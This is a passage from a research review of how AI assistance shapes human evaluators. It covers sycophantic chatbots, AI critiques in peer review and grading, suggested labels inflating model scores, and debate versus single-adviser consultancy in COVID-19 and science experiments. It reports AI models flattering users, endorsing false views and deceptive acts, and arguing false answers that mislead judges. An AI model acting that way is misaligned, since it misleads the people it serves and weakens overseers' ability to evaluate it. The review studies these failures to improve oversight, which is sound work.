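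Either way, the AI kept most of its persuasive effect. The message made people discount the AI's arguments without making them hold their original belief more firmly, which again fits the milder form of the confirmation view. It also means that deference depends on reputation, so two evaluators could read the same accurate critique and respond differently because one had heard that the AI's company supported the opposing party.

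### When the AI agrees

In ordinary use, an AI is at least as likely to agree with people as to argue with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when it is false. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deception or illegal acts. In the paper's experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it.

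In three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). People also preferred these chatbots and tended not to notice that the chatbots were biased. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers warn of AI "echo chambers".

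This is amplification, and it doesn't require people to misread contrary evidence, because the chatbot offers very little. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 83 people used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. The chatbot opposed their views, supported them or gave both sides. The opposing chatbot changed people's opinions most, but they trusted it less. If evaluators can choose their own assistant, many will probably choose one that doesn't challenge their views.

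### An agreeable AI that narrowed disagreement

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists often study. The tasks included deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings, and working out a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided right away or first talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic.

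The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the way the person was leaning. Yet talking to it weakened people's leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the difference between the average choices of people leaning each way. This difference was 1.03 standard deviations without AI, and the chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had predicted that polarisation would increase.

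The size of the reduction depends on how three tasks with only two options are analysed. On those tasks, a person who changes their mind can only move to the opposite choice, so extra noise looks like depolarisation. Using people's certainty instead of their choices for these tasks gave a reduction of 0.13.

The researchers' explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things people haven't considered. For example, someone inclined to send the stranger nothing may not have noticed that the experimenters double any amount sent. People's errors on tasks with a correct answer fell by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that some of the change in their answers was correction. Deference to the chatbot could also have contributed, since people who follow the same adviser end up giving more similar answers.

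Conlon and Schwardmann address the apparent conflict with Rathje and colleagues' results by pointing out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments. They add that the shifts came from models explicitly told to be sycophantic or the opposite. Their own extra-sycophantic chatbot, with 77% of its considerations on the person's side, left polarisation about where it was without any AI. So more sycophancy pushed people towards their initial views in both sets of experiments, but the experiments differed in how much useful information pushed the other way.

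The tasks probably explain much of that difference. Participants had learned about the economic tasks a few minutes earlier and had only a vague leaning, so a chatbot could easily tell them something new. On a heated political issue, most people have already heard the main arguments. An evaluator checking an unfamiliar calculation is like those participants, while one judging a chatbot's answer about abortion is closer to someone who already knows the arguments.

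The studies also measured different things. Rathje and colleagues measured how extreme and confident people's attitudes were. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly measured choices, often with money at stake, and a person's choice can become more moderate while their confidence rises. In their experiment, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot became surer that they had chosen well. The extra-sycophantic chatbot raised certainty even more but reduced errors by less, which is a warning sign of amplification, though the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

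As Conlon and Schwardmann note, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to avoid sycophancy. This comparison shows the effect of sycophancy, but not whether people would have been better off without any AI.

### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

People may become overconfident after talking to a sycophantic AI even if they reason well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who has a hypothesis and asks an AI for examples. The user assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what is really out there, but the AI picks examples that fit the hypothesis. In the paper's notation, h* is the user's hypothesis and d is an example:

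what the user assumes: d ~ p(d | true process)

what the AI does: d ~ p(d | h*)

Suppose a secret rule determines which whole numbers from 1 to 100 are allowed. A user thinks there is a 20% chance that it allows only even numbers and an 80% chance that it allows all of them, which is the truth. If examples are drawn at random, any given even number is twice as likely to come up when only the 50 even numbers are allowed, so each even example doubles the odds of the user's even-only hypothesis. After five even examples, the user is 89% sure of it. A fair sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one odd number, which would have ruled the hypothesis out.

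All five examples were real, and the user applied Bayes' rule correctly. Unlike the people in Rabin and Schrag's model, the user had no contrary evidence to misread, so training evaluators to be open-minded would not solve the problem. Asking the AI for counterexamples to the rule being tested would help more.

Batista and Griffiths ran a version of Peter Wason's 1960 rule-discovery task, in which people guess the rule behind a sequence such as 2, 4, 6. Many guess a rule that is too narrow and test only sequences that fit it. In the new version, participants worked with chatbots instructed to give different kinds of feedback, some confirming the person's guess and some challenging it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that AI may increase confirmation bias in this task.

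*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a whole conversation. The user expresses a view, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more confident, sometimes nearly certain of something outlandish. In simulations, neither preventing the chatbot from making false claims nor telling users that it might be sycophantic eliminated the effect. The failure of the first remedy matches the conspiracy experiments, in which carefully chosen facts still misled people.

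The word "ideal" in the title describes how the user updates, not what they assume about the chatbot. If all of a reasoner's assumptions were correct, only about 1% of the claims they became 99% sure of would be false. A user who is often confident and wrong must therefore be mistaken about how the chatbot chooses what to say. A general warning that it may flatter people doesn't tell them how much to discount a particular reply. The results come from simulations, so they show that a spiral is possible but not how often it happens to real people.

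### Advice that matches a first judgement

An AI that isn't sycophantic can still confirm a person's mistake by making the same one. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then to estimate again at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction shown.

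Experts were more likely to agree with the AI in their final answer when its figure was close to their own earlier error. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation. The usual measures of reliance leave out such cases, where the judge is wrong and the AI agrees. Experts also weighted advice differently depending on whether it matched their first judgement, and their confidence generally rose when it did.

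Part of the link could arise without any bias. An expert who gives nearly the same estimate each time will end up close to the AI whenever the AI was close to their first estimate, even if they ignore the AI. The rise in confidence is harder to explain this way and fits amplification. Experts with a timer running relied more on the AI overall, but their reliance depended less on whether it matched their first judgement. They seem to have moved from confirming their own opinion towards deferring to the AI.

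Rosbach and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. The physicians had no reason to change their minds, so an adviser that makes different mistakes from its user would be more useful than an equally accurate one that makes the same mistakes.

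In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues gave 81 people short descriptions of symptoms and asked them to choose one of three diagnoses. A recorded voice, presented as an AI, then agreed or disagreed. People changed their answer in 45.7% of cases when the voice disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement. It made no difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical.

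A sensible person could produce much the same pattern without bias, although the researchers interpret it as confirmation bias. Suppose a judge is 60% sure of one of two answers and consults an independent adviser who is right 75% of the time. If the adviser agrees, the judge should become 82% sure. If the adviser disagrees, the judge should switch and be 67% sure of the new answer. This unbiased judge changes their answer only after disagreement and gains more confidence from agreement. The experiment does show considerable deference, since people often abandoned their diagnosis for one that the researchers had scripted without regard to whether it was correct.

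Röthlingshöfer and colleagues review an earlier experiment that gives better evidence of bias. People bet on their own judgement and could change the bet after seeing a partner's opinion. Agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it. For the judge in the example, disagreement should have the larger effect, removing 27 points of confidence in the first answer, while agreement should add 22. People also took account of how strongly a partner agreed with them, but not of how strongly a partner disagreed. Other work in the same review found that people gain confidence from several agreeing opinions even when the opinions are redundant. An evaluator who gets the same answer from three copies of one model could easily make that mistake.

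### From changing attitudes to judging answers

Only the medical experiments gave people a task close to evaluation, because they had to decide on an answer with an AI's answer in front of them. The persuasion experiments asked participants for their own opinion of a theory or policy, but didn't ask them to grade the AI's arguments, look for its errors or choose between two of its replies. People given those tasks might be more critical, or might get tired and check less.

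People's public statements can also differ from their private beliefs. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to the AI. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, the proportion rose by no more than 9 points with any model, even though most of the models had changed private belief about as much in both directions. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share. Evaluators whose names appear on their verdicts might be similarly cautious.

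Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, directly compared AI's effects on attitudes and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the second, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, too few for a precise estimate. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies for getting them to sign.

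The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mostly among people who already had. Measuring only attitudes would have captured this persuasion but missed the amplification, in which supporters became more willing to act on their existing beliefs.

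## What critiques and suggested labels do to a reviewer's own view

A debate gives the judge a case for each side, but a critique argues only against the work. Its effect therefore depends on what the judge already thinks of that work. If an AI lists a paper's weaknesses, a reviewer who admired the paper has to deal with objections, while a reviewer who disliked it gets more reasons for the same opinion. Nobody defends the paper unless its authors later get a chance to reply.

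The choice of what to criticise matters too. Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two chatbot essays on masks. Each essay has four flaws, one of which the evaluator would notice without help. If an AI critic points out the other three flaws in the first essay and nobody criticises the second, the evaluator sees four flaws in the first and one in the second. The evaluator then prefers the second essay only because nobody criticised it, even though every comment on the first was accurate.

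A reviewer who hasn't yet formed a view may start from the critique, consider the flaws it lists, and never look for others.

### More flaws found, including some that don't exist

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found more flaws than people who worked without them. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

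By 2026, AI critiques had become part of real decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one review labelled as AI-written, alongside the human ones. The AI review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation.

An optional survey drew 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points). Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed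 that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

Of these reviewers and committee members, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. This is weak evidence that the AI reviews had little influence, because people can't always tell what has influenced them and those who answered had chosen to take part. Every paper in full review also got an AI review, so Biswas and colleagues had no papers without AI reviews for comparison.

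### When the critique comes first

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* includes a small trial in which four newly recruited researchers read an AI critique of a paper before forming a view and rating it. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote the critique, which was detailed but gave no score. The machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected the paper. The new researchers rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

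The paper suggests that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four raters near the borderline. With only four raters, their agreement could also be luck. If reviewers in general gave scores of 3, 6 and 8 in the same proportions as the original four, four new reviewers working independently would all give the same score about 7% of the time.

The two groups also scored the paper under different conditions. The original reviewers had read it, and their scores date from after the authors replied to them. Two of the four new raters never opened the paper, so they could disagree about little except how to interpret the critique. The two who opened it both gave it a 5. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, but one of the two who had opened the paper thought the process made their work worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

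However, the critique did not determine a particular score. When the researchers asked ChatGPT which rating its own critique supported, it answered 8. ChatGPT may have been generous, because it also read two of the four human reviews as more favourable than their scores. Still, the same list of strengths and weaknesses was compatible with both a borderline rejection and a clear acceptance, so a critique can show that a flaw exists without settling how much it should count.

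Whether a critique has corrected a reviewer's view is often partly a question of values. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* examines ten criteria that peer reviewers use and finds that they can check only one, complete reporting, fairly reliably during review. For others, including novelty and importance, it finds no reliable answer to check against. So if a critique brings reviewers' scores closer together, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether it corrected the reviewers or just gave them the same priorities.

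### When the reviewer has already decided

Reviewers for ICLR's 2025 conference got help from an AI tool after they had submitted their reviews. The tool emailed them suggestions when it found vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper or an unprofessional tone. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of these reviewers and interviewed nine.

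In the survey, 78% said they had considered revising their review, but only 57% did so. That figure is probably much higher than usual because the participants were volunteers. Chen and colleagues cite a randomised trial of more than 20,000 ICLR reviews in which reviewers revised only about a quarter of them. Most of the changes that survey participants described were additions or clearer wording, and one reviewer said they had changed some language "but not my decisions".

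More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes (a correlation of −0.30). One interviewee, who had reviewed more than 50 papers, said they were probably more confident in their own review than in the AI. Reviewers may have been protecting their first opinion, but several also called the suggestions generic, and ignoring unhelpful advice is reasonable. The tool's suggestions were mostly to explain their views better, which gave reviewers little reason to change a score. The survey had 51 volunteers, so it is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

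*EduPanel* (2026) gives a clearer test, because the researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and so knew which ratings were wrong. Experts who checked the ratings caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. At these overall rates, if one in ten of the AI's ratings were wrong, only about a third of the experts' objections would concern real errors.

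The experts rarely changed their own ratings. This protected them from the AI's errors, but they also gained little when the AI was right, adopting its view in only 16% of those cases.

### Overly strict and overly generous marks

Grading offers better field evidence, because teachers judge many similar pieces of work against written criteria. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, ran a randomised trial in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Each assistant marked one assignment with AI help and another without. For each criterion, the AI highlighted relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the criterion, and drafted a comment. The assistants could accept, change or ignore any of this.

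The assistants overturned 11.3% of the AI's judgements. Their scores became more consistent with one another when they used the AI, but marking took as long as before. Consistent marking is fairer to students in one sense, though it could also mean the assistants shared the AI's mistakes.

The assistants overturned more than four of the AI's judgements per essay on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer marking criteria. This explanation fits the pattern better than the possibility that the assistants came to trust the AI and stopped checking it, because different assistants used the AI on each assignment, and within each assignment the rate barely changed between students' first and final drafts.

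In interviews, assistants said the AI tended to be too strict, but that they preferred this to an AI that was too generous. If the AI wrongly says that a student has left something out, the assistant can reread the essay and find it, but the assistant has no reason to look again if the AI wrongly says that the student has covered everything. For the same reason, AI critics that raise too many objections are preferable to critics that raise too few, at least when reviewers have time to check the objections.

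But the assistants only reported this preference, and the trial did not measure how often they corrected each kind of mistake. They could describe only the mistakes they had noticed, so we can't tell from the interviews how many overly generous marks they missed. The assistants also knew the subject well, having all earned top grades in the course. A less knowledgeable reviewer might accept a false objection without realizing it was false.

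The design of the review form can also affect reviewers' judgments. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for companies' greenhouse-gas emissions against tables from the companies' reports. The researchers had prepared the figures but told participants that they came from an AI. Participants marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to type in a correction for each one. They accepted more false figures but also rejected fewer true ones, so their accuracy changed little. That would still be a worse result for an overseer whose job is to catch errors.

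People were also limited by what they could check. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, although Beck and colleagues knew the attitudes of fewer than half the participants. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no clear difference, which is reassuring given that the radiologists in the earlier experiment deferred to a system whose first ten suggestions were correct. Everyone in Beck and colleagues' experiment saw a suggested figure, so it can't show how well people would have done without one.

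### Suggested labels

A suggested label is even easier to accept than a critique because it comes with no argument to read. Schroeder and colleagues tested suggested labels on a subjective task, collecting more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "not wanting to get the virus". Some participants saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw none.

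The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels people also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of displaying the suggestions.

| Number of people out of five who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Full agreement was most common when the interface had already highlighted the model's choices. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, also shifted people's labels, though somewhat less. Both models are now old, but a newer one might suggest better labels, which people would have at least as much reason to accept.

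People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers but no faster. In the New York experiment they took 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 without suggestions, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They did about as well as the others on simple questions that checked whether they understood the task, so they don't seem to have stopped paying attention.

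By the definitions used here, this looks more like deference than amplification. But nobody recorded what participants would have chosen by themselves, so the experiment can compare groups but can't show who changed their mind. It also can't rule out some correction, because with 20 labels to consider, a suggestion may remind someone of a fitting label they would have overlooked.

The shift can change what a study appears to find. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them. A health department that saw only the results with suggestions might decide to publish more statistics, though the results without them would have given it little reason to.

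### Why suggested labels inflate a model's score

When people see a model's labels before choosing their own, the model helps to write the answer key that researchers score it against. A worked example shows how large the effect can be. A common measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × labels in common / (model's labels + people's labels)

Suppose a model and a group of people each assign 100 labels, and 40 of them match. The model's F1 score is 0.40. Now suppose the people see the model's labels before they start. They keep their own 100 and add 30 of the model's other 60 labels, which they would otherwise have left out. They now have 130 labels, 70 of which match the model's, and the model's score rises to 0.61 even though its labels haven't changed.

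In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked without help and 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79. Using more reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same suggestions. A second model isn't necessarily a good check either, because the two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided people.

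Some of the rise could be real if people had overlooked labels that fit. Researchers could test this by asking a new group whether each disputed label fits, without saying whether a person or a model proposed it. On a subjective task, though, the new group may also disagree, and then no single score describes the model's accuracy.

The grading trial has a milder version of the same problem. Students who received feedback written with AI help scored about five percentage points higher on their final essays. But Lu and colleagues scored those essays with the same AI marking process that had produced the suggestions, so part of the gain may come from essays matching the way the AI applies the criteria. The two groups did about equally well on a separate test of what they had learned, which people marked without knowing which students had received the AI-assisted feedback.

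Lu and colleagues defend their scoring by noting that the assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements. This is weak support, because the assistants had seen those judgements. An expert who marked 60 essays by hand provided a better check, and the AI matched 84.6% of the expert's judgements. The two figures come from different sets of essays but are close, perhaps because detailed criteria leave less room for a suggestion to sway people.

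### Showing help before or after a first judgement

The teaching assistants said that seeing the AI's help first drew their attention to mistakes they had missed, and a reviewer with no idea where to start would probably benefit most. But reviewers who see the help first no longer make independent judgements. If four people read the same critique and then agree, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

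Asking for the reviewer's own answer first preserves that independence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe this as a form of "cognitive forcing", meant to make people think before they see the AI's output. It also gives researchers a baseline and, according to evidence cited by Jain and colleagues, reduces blind reliance on AI. The drawback is that reviewers may stick with their own answer even when the AI is right, as the experts who checked the ratings of teaching videos usually did.

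Comparing the ICLR reviewers with the four people who read ChatGPT's critique can't show how much timing matters, because the two groups differed in much more than when they saw the help. For example, the reviewers got comments on their writing, while the four raters got comments on the paper.

Some of the resistance at ICLR may have come from reluctance to redo finished work rather than from fixed opinions. One interviewee said they wouldn't revise a review once they had finished writing it. If that reluctance is the problem, reviewers could record a quick private rating and a sentence of explanation, then read the critique, and only then write the full review. They would have an independent view on record but much less finished work to defend. People may still cling to a quick rating, so this would need testing.

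The kind of help the AI gives also matters. Warren and colleagues had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind the verdict and found them the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation.

In early trials of the same study, participants only had to say whether the claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them engage with the AI. Their original behaviour would be desirable in an evaluator who is supposed to judge independently.

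This suggests splitting a critique in two. The reviewer could first see which passages to check, to help with the facts, and give a rating. The AI's opinion of how serious each flaw is would come afterwards, because the reviewer's own priorities matter most in that judgment. A trial could compare this with showing the whole critique first, showing it last and not showing it at all. Some critiques would need to include deliberately false objections, to distinguish reviewers who are correcting mistakes from those who are deferring to the AI.

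## Debate against a single adviser when judges start with opposing beliefs

In two experiments, researchers recorded what human judges believed, then gave them help that was sometimes wrong. Rahman and colleagues used expert-checked claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold firm views. Carro and colleagues used scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. Both experiments compared debate with consultancy, where the single adviser is right half the time.

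In both experiments, judges ended up more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate was no more likely than consultancy to correct judges who started with the wrong answer. It did better because consultants talked many judges out of an initially correct answer, which rarely happened in debates.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and picked 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

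Each judge marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds with one consultant or two debaters and answered again, which took about 11 minutes in all. GPT-4o played every AI role, and judges could question it in each round. The researchers gave the AIs web pages to cite, including misinformation that supported the false side. Judges couldn't open these pages, so they had only the arguments to help them decide whom to believe when two debaters cited conflicting sources. Khan and colleagues' judges had an easier job, because a program told them which quotations were genuine.

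There were 448 sessions of each format. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. (Judges usually took part in several sessions, so these figures and the ones below count sessions, not people.)

Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 4.7 points cover all the sceptics' sessions, including those in which they started right, although Rahman and colleagues describe the figure as help for sceptics "who initially misjudge claims". Part of the gap existed before the sessions began, since sceptics started at 62.0% in debate and 59.3% in consultancy. Their accuracy improved by only 2 points more with debate than with consultancy.

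The difference between the two camps may be due to chance. When the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounted for repeated sessions by the same person, they found no significant evidence that debate helped one camp more than the other (p = 0.13).

Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change for the published version and report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the advantage on climate was presumably closer to 4.

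The two camps differed little in accuracy before any help. Mainstream judges were right in 63% to 64% of sessions, and sceptics in 59% to 62%. Many of the claims had little to do with the views that divided them, such as their opinions of vaccines. One was about whether men have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and another was about how long droplets from talking stay in the air. On other claims, the correct answer fitted the sceptics' views. For example, it is true that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. A judge's camp is therefore a poor guide to whether they started out wrong, and it is more useful to sort the sessions by the judge's first answer.

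### What became of right and wrong first answers

The published tables allow this for consultancy, and they also show whether the consultant was arguing for the truth.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
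| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

Of the judges who started with the wrong answer, 74.7% switched when a consultant argued for the truth, while 49.3% of those who started with the right answer kept it when a consultant argued against it. These percentages are the relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance described earlier. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, the figures were 34% and 80%, so Rahman and colleagues' judges were much more willing to follow an AI that contradicted them. The most likely reason is that their AI argued its case and answered questions, whereas the AI in those datasets mostly just gave an answer.

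Rahman and colleagues write that in consultancy, "disagreement frequently triggers resistance". Their table doesn't support this very well. Judges switched in 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them (133 of 223).

Judges gave in more often when the consultant was right (75% of the time) than when the consultant was wrong (51%). Accuracy still fell slightly, because more judges started right than wrong, so wrong consultants had more chances to mislead them. Across all sessions, consultancy corrected 79 of 173 wrong first answers (46%) and turned 85 of 275 right ones wrong (31%). By the definition used here, that counts as correction despite the drop in accuracy.

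In debate, judges corrected 74 of 165 wrong first answers (45%) and abandoned 43 of 283 right ones (15%). In consultancy, judges corrected wrong answers at the same rate but abandoned right ones twice as often.

If a consultant were equally likely to be truthful or lying, judges who started wrong would end up right 47% of the time, the average of 74.7% with a truthful consultant and 18.9% with a lying one. Debate got 45% of such judges to the right answer, so it did no better. Judges who started right would end up right 69% of the time with the consultant, compared with 85% after debate.

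This is probably because one debater always argues for what the judge already believes. That debater rebuts the false case if the judge is right, but defends the mistake if the judge is wrong. The true case persuaded 75% of initially wrong judges when unopposed and 45% when opposed. The false case persuaded 51% of initially right judges when unopposed and 15% when opposed.

Opposition weakened both cases, but it seems to have weakened the false one more. It cut the odds of switching by a factor of 3.6 for judges who started out wrong and by a factor of 5.7 for judges who started out right. Irving and colleagues' claim about lies and refutations predicts a difference in this direction, but with this many sessions, the difference could easily be chance.

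Mainstream judges had the most to gain from an opponent because they did badly without one. They kept a right answer against a wrong consultant only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Across all sessions, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates, compared with about 15% and 11% for sceptics. Sceptics were also more likely to reject a wrong consultant who agreed with them (28%, compared with 9% for mainstream judges). They followed right consultants nearly as often as mainstream judges did, so they seem to have been better at spotting bad arguments, not just more stubborn. People who distrust official advice may also be warier of a confident AI. But these comparisons rest on only 40 to 76 sessions per group, and nobody predicted the differences.

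### Judges who were sure of themselves

A judge's confidence is a better guide to the strength of their prior belief than which camp they belong to. Rahman and colleagues call confidence ratings below 40 low, those from 40 to 70 moderate, and those above 70 strong. The table gives the switching rate for each group, and the last column shows the group's initial accuracy, as implied by their percentages.

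| First confidence rating | Format | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Debate | 61.5% | 11.8% | 57% → 77% |
| Low | Consultancy | 53.6% | 40.7% | 49% → 56% |
| Moderate | Debate | 50.0% | 20.2% | 56% → 67% |
| Moderate | Consultancy | 46.5% | 35.6% | 55% → 56% |
| Strong | Debate | 33.3% | 13.1% | 70% → 71% |
| Strong | Consultancy | 41.9% | 26.7% | 69% → 63% |

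Debate barely improved the accuracy of confident judges. In their sessions, which were about half of all debate sessions, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one 23 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 21 times. Nearly all of the improvement came from judges who had been unsure.

Confident judges had fewer mistakes to correct because they were more often right to begin with. Those who were wrong switched more than twice as often as those who were right, but two-thirds of the mistaken judges were still wrong after hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained more from debate, by about 4 points, but the difference was not significant.

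Consultancy corrected slightly more of these judges than debate, 31 of 74 against 23 of 69, but the difference was not significant. If it is real, it is probably because, as already noted, about half of the judges in consultancy heard the truth from an adviser whom nobody contradicted.

There are also signs of amplification. Mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong became about 20 points more confident after consultancy and about 10 points more confident after debate. The increase after consultancy is unsurprising because the consultant had agreed with the judge's mistake in 39 of those 48 sessions. The judges in debate became more confident even though they had heard three rounds of argument against their answer.

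Overall calibration improved with debate, where the Brier score fell from 0.272 to 0.231, and worsened with consultancy, where it rose from 0.266 to 0.335. The levels are hard to interpret because the score treats a rating of 30 as a 30% chance of being right, but before a debate, judges with ratings below 40 were right more than half the time. The opposite movements of the two scores are more informative than their size.

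### False beliefs about unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues wanted judges whose beliefs were wrong about half the time but not deeply held, so they chose ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and "mirror life", which is built from mirror images of natural biological molecules. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about the topic, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then answered a more specific question, such as what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true answer was that it banned such flights, and the false one was that it paid for research and later decided the idea was not viable.

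After giving this answer and a confidence rating, participants either read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant, and then answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Each person took part in only one session, so learning from one format could not affect how they did in the other.

Accuracy rose significantly among the 92 people who read a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

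A significant change in one format but not the other does not show that the formats differ. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than with a single adviser, but the groups were small, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to 24 points. Comparing gains favors debate much more, since accuracy rose by 16 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with a single adviser, but the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more mistakes to correct.

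The researchers tried to avoid this by balancing how many judges in each group held the false general belief, and they came fairly close, with 49% in debate and 40% in consultancy. But even among judges with that belief, those in debate got the specific question right only 20% of the time before any help, compared with 37.5% in consultancy. Neither group had seen an argument yet, so the difference must come from chance or from the particular questions they received.

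Switching rates avoid most of the problem because they don't depend on how many judges were right at the start. The last column below uses these rates to estimate what judges' final accuracy would have been if exactly half had been right at the start.

| Study and format | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong | Final accuracy from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 65% |
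| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 57% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 62% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 49% |

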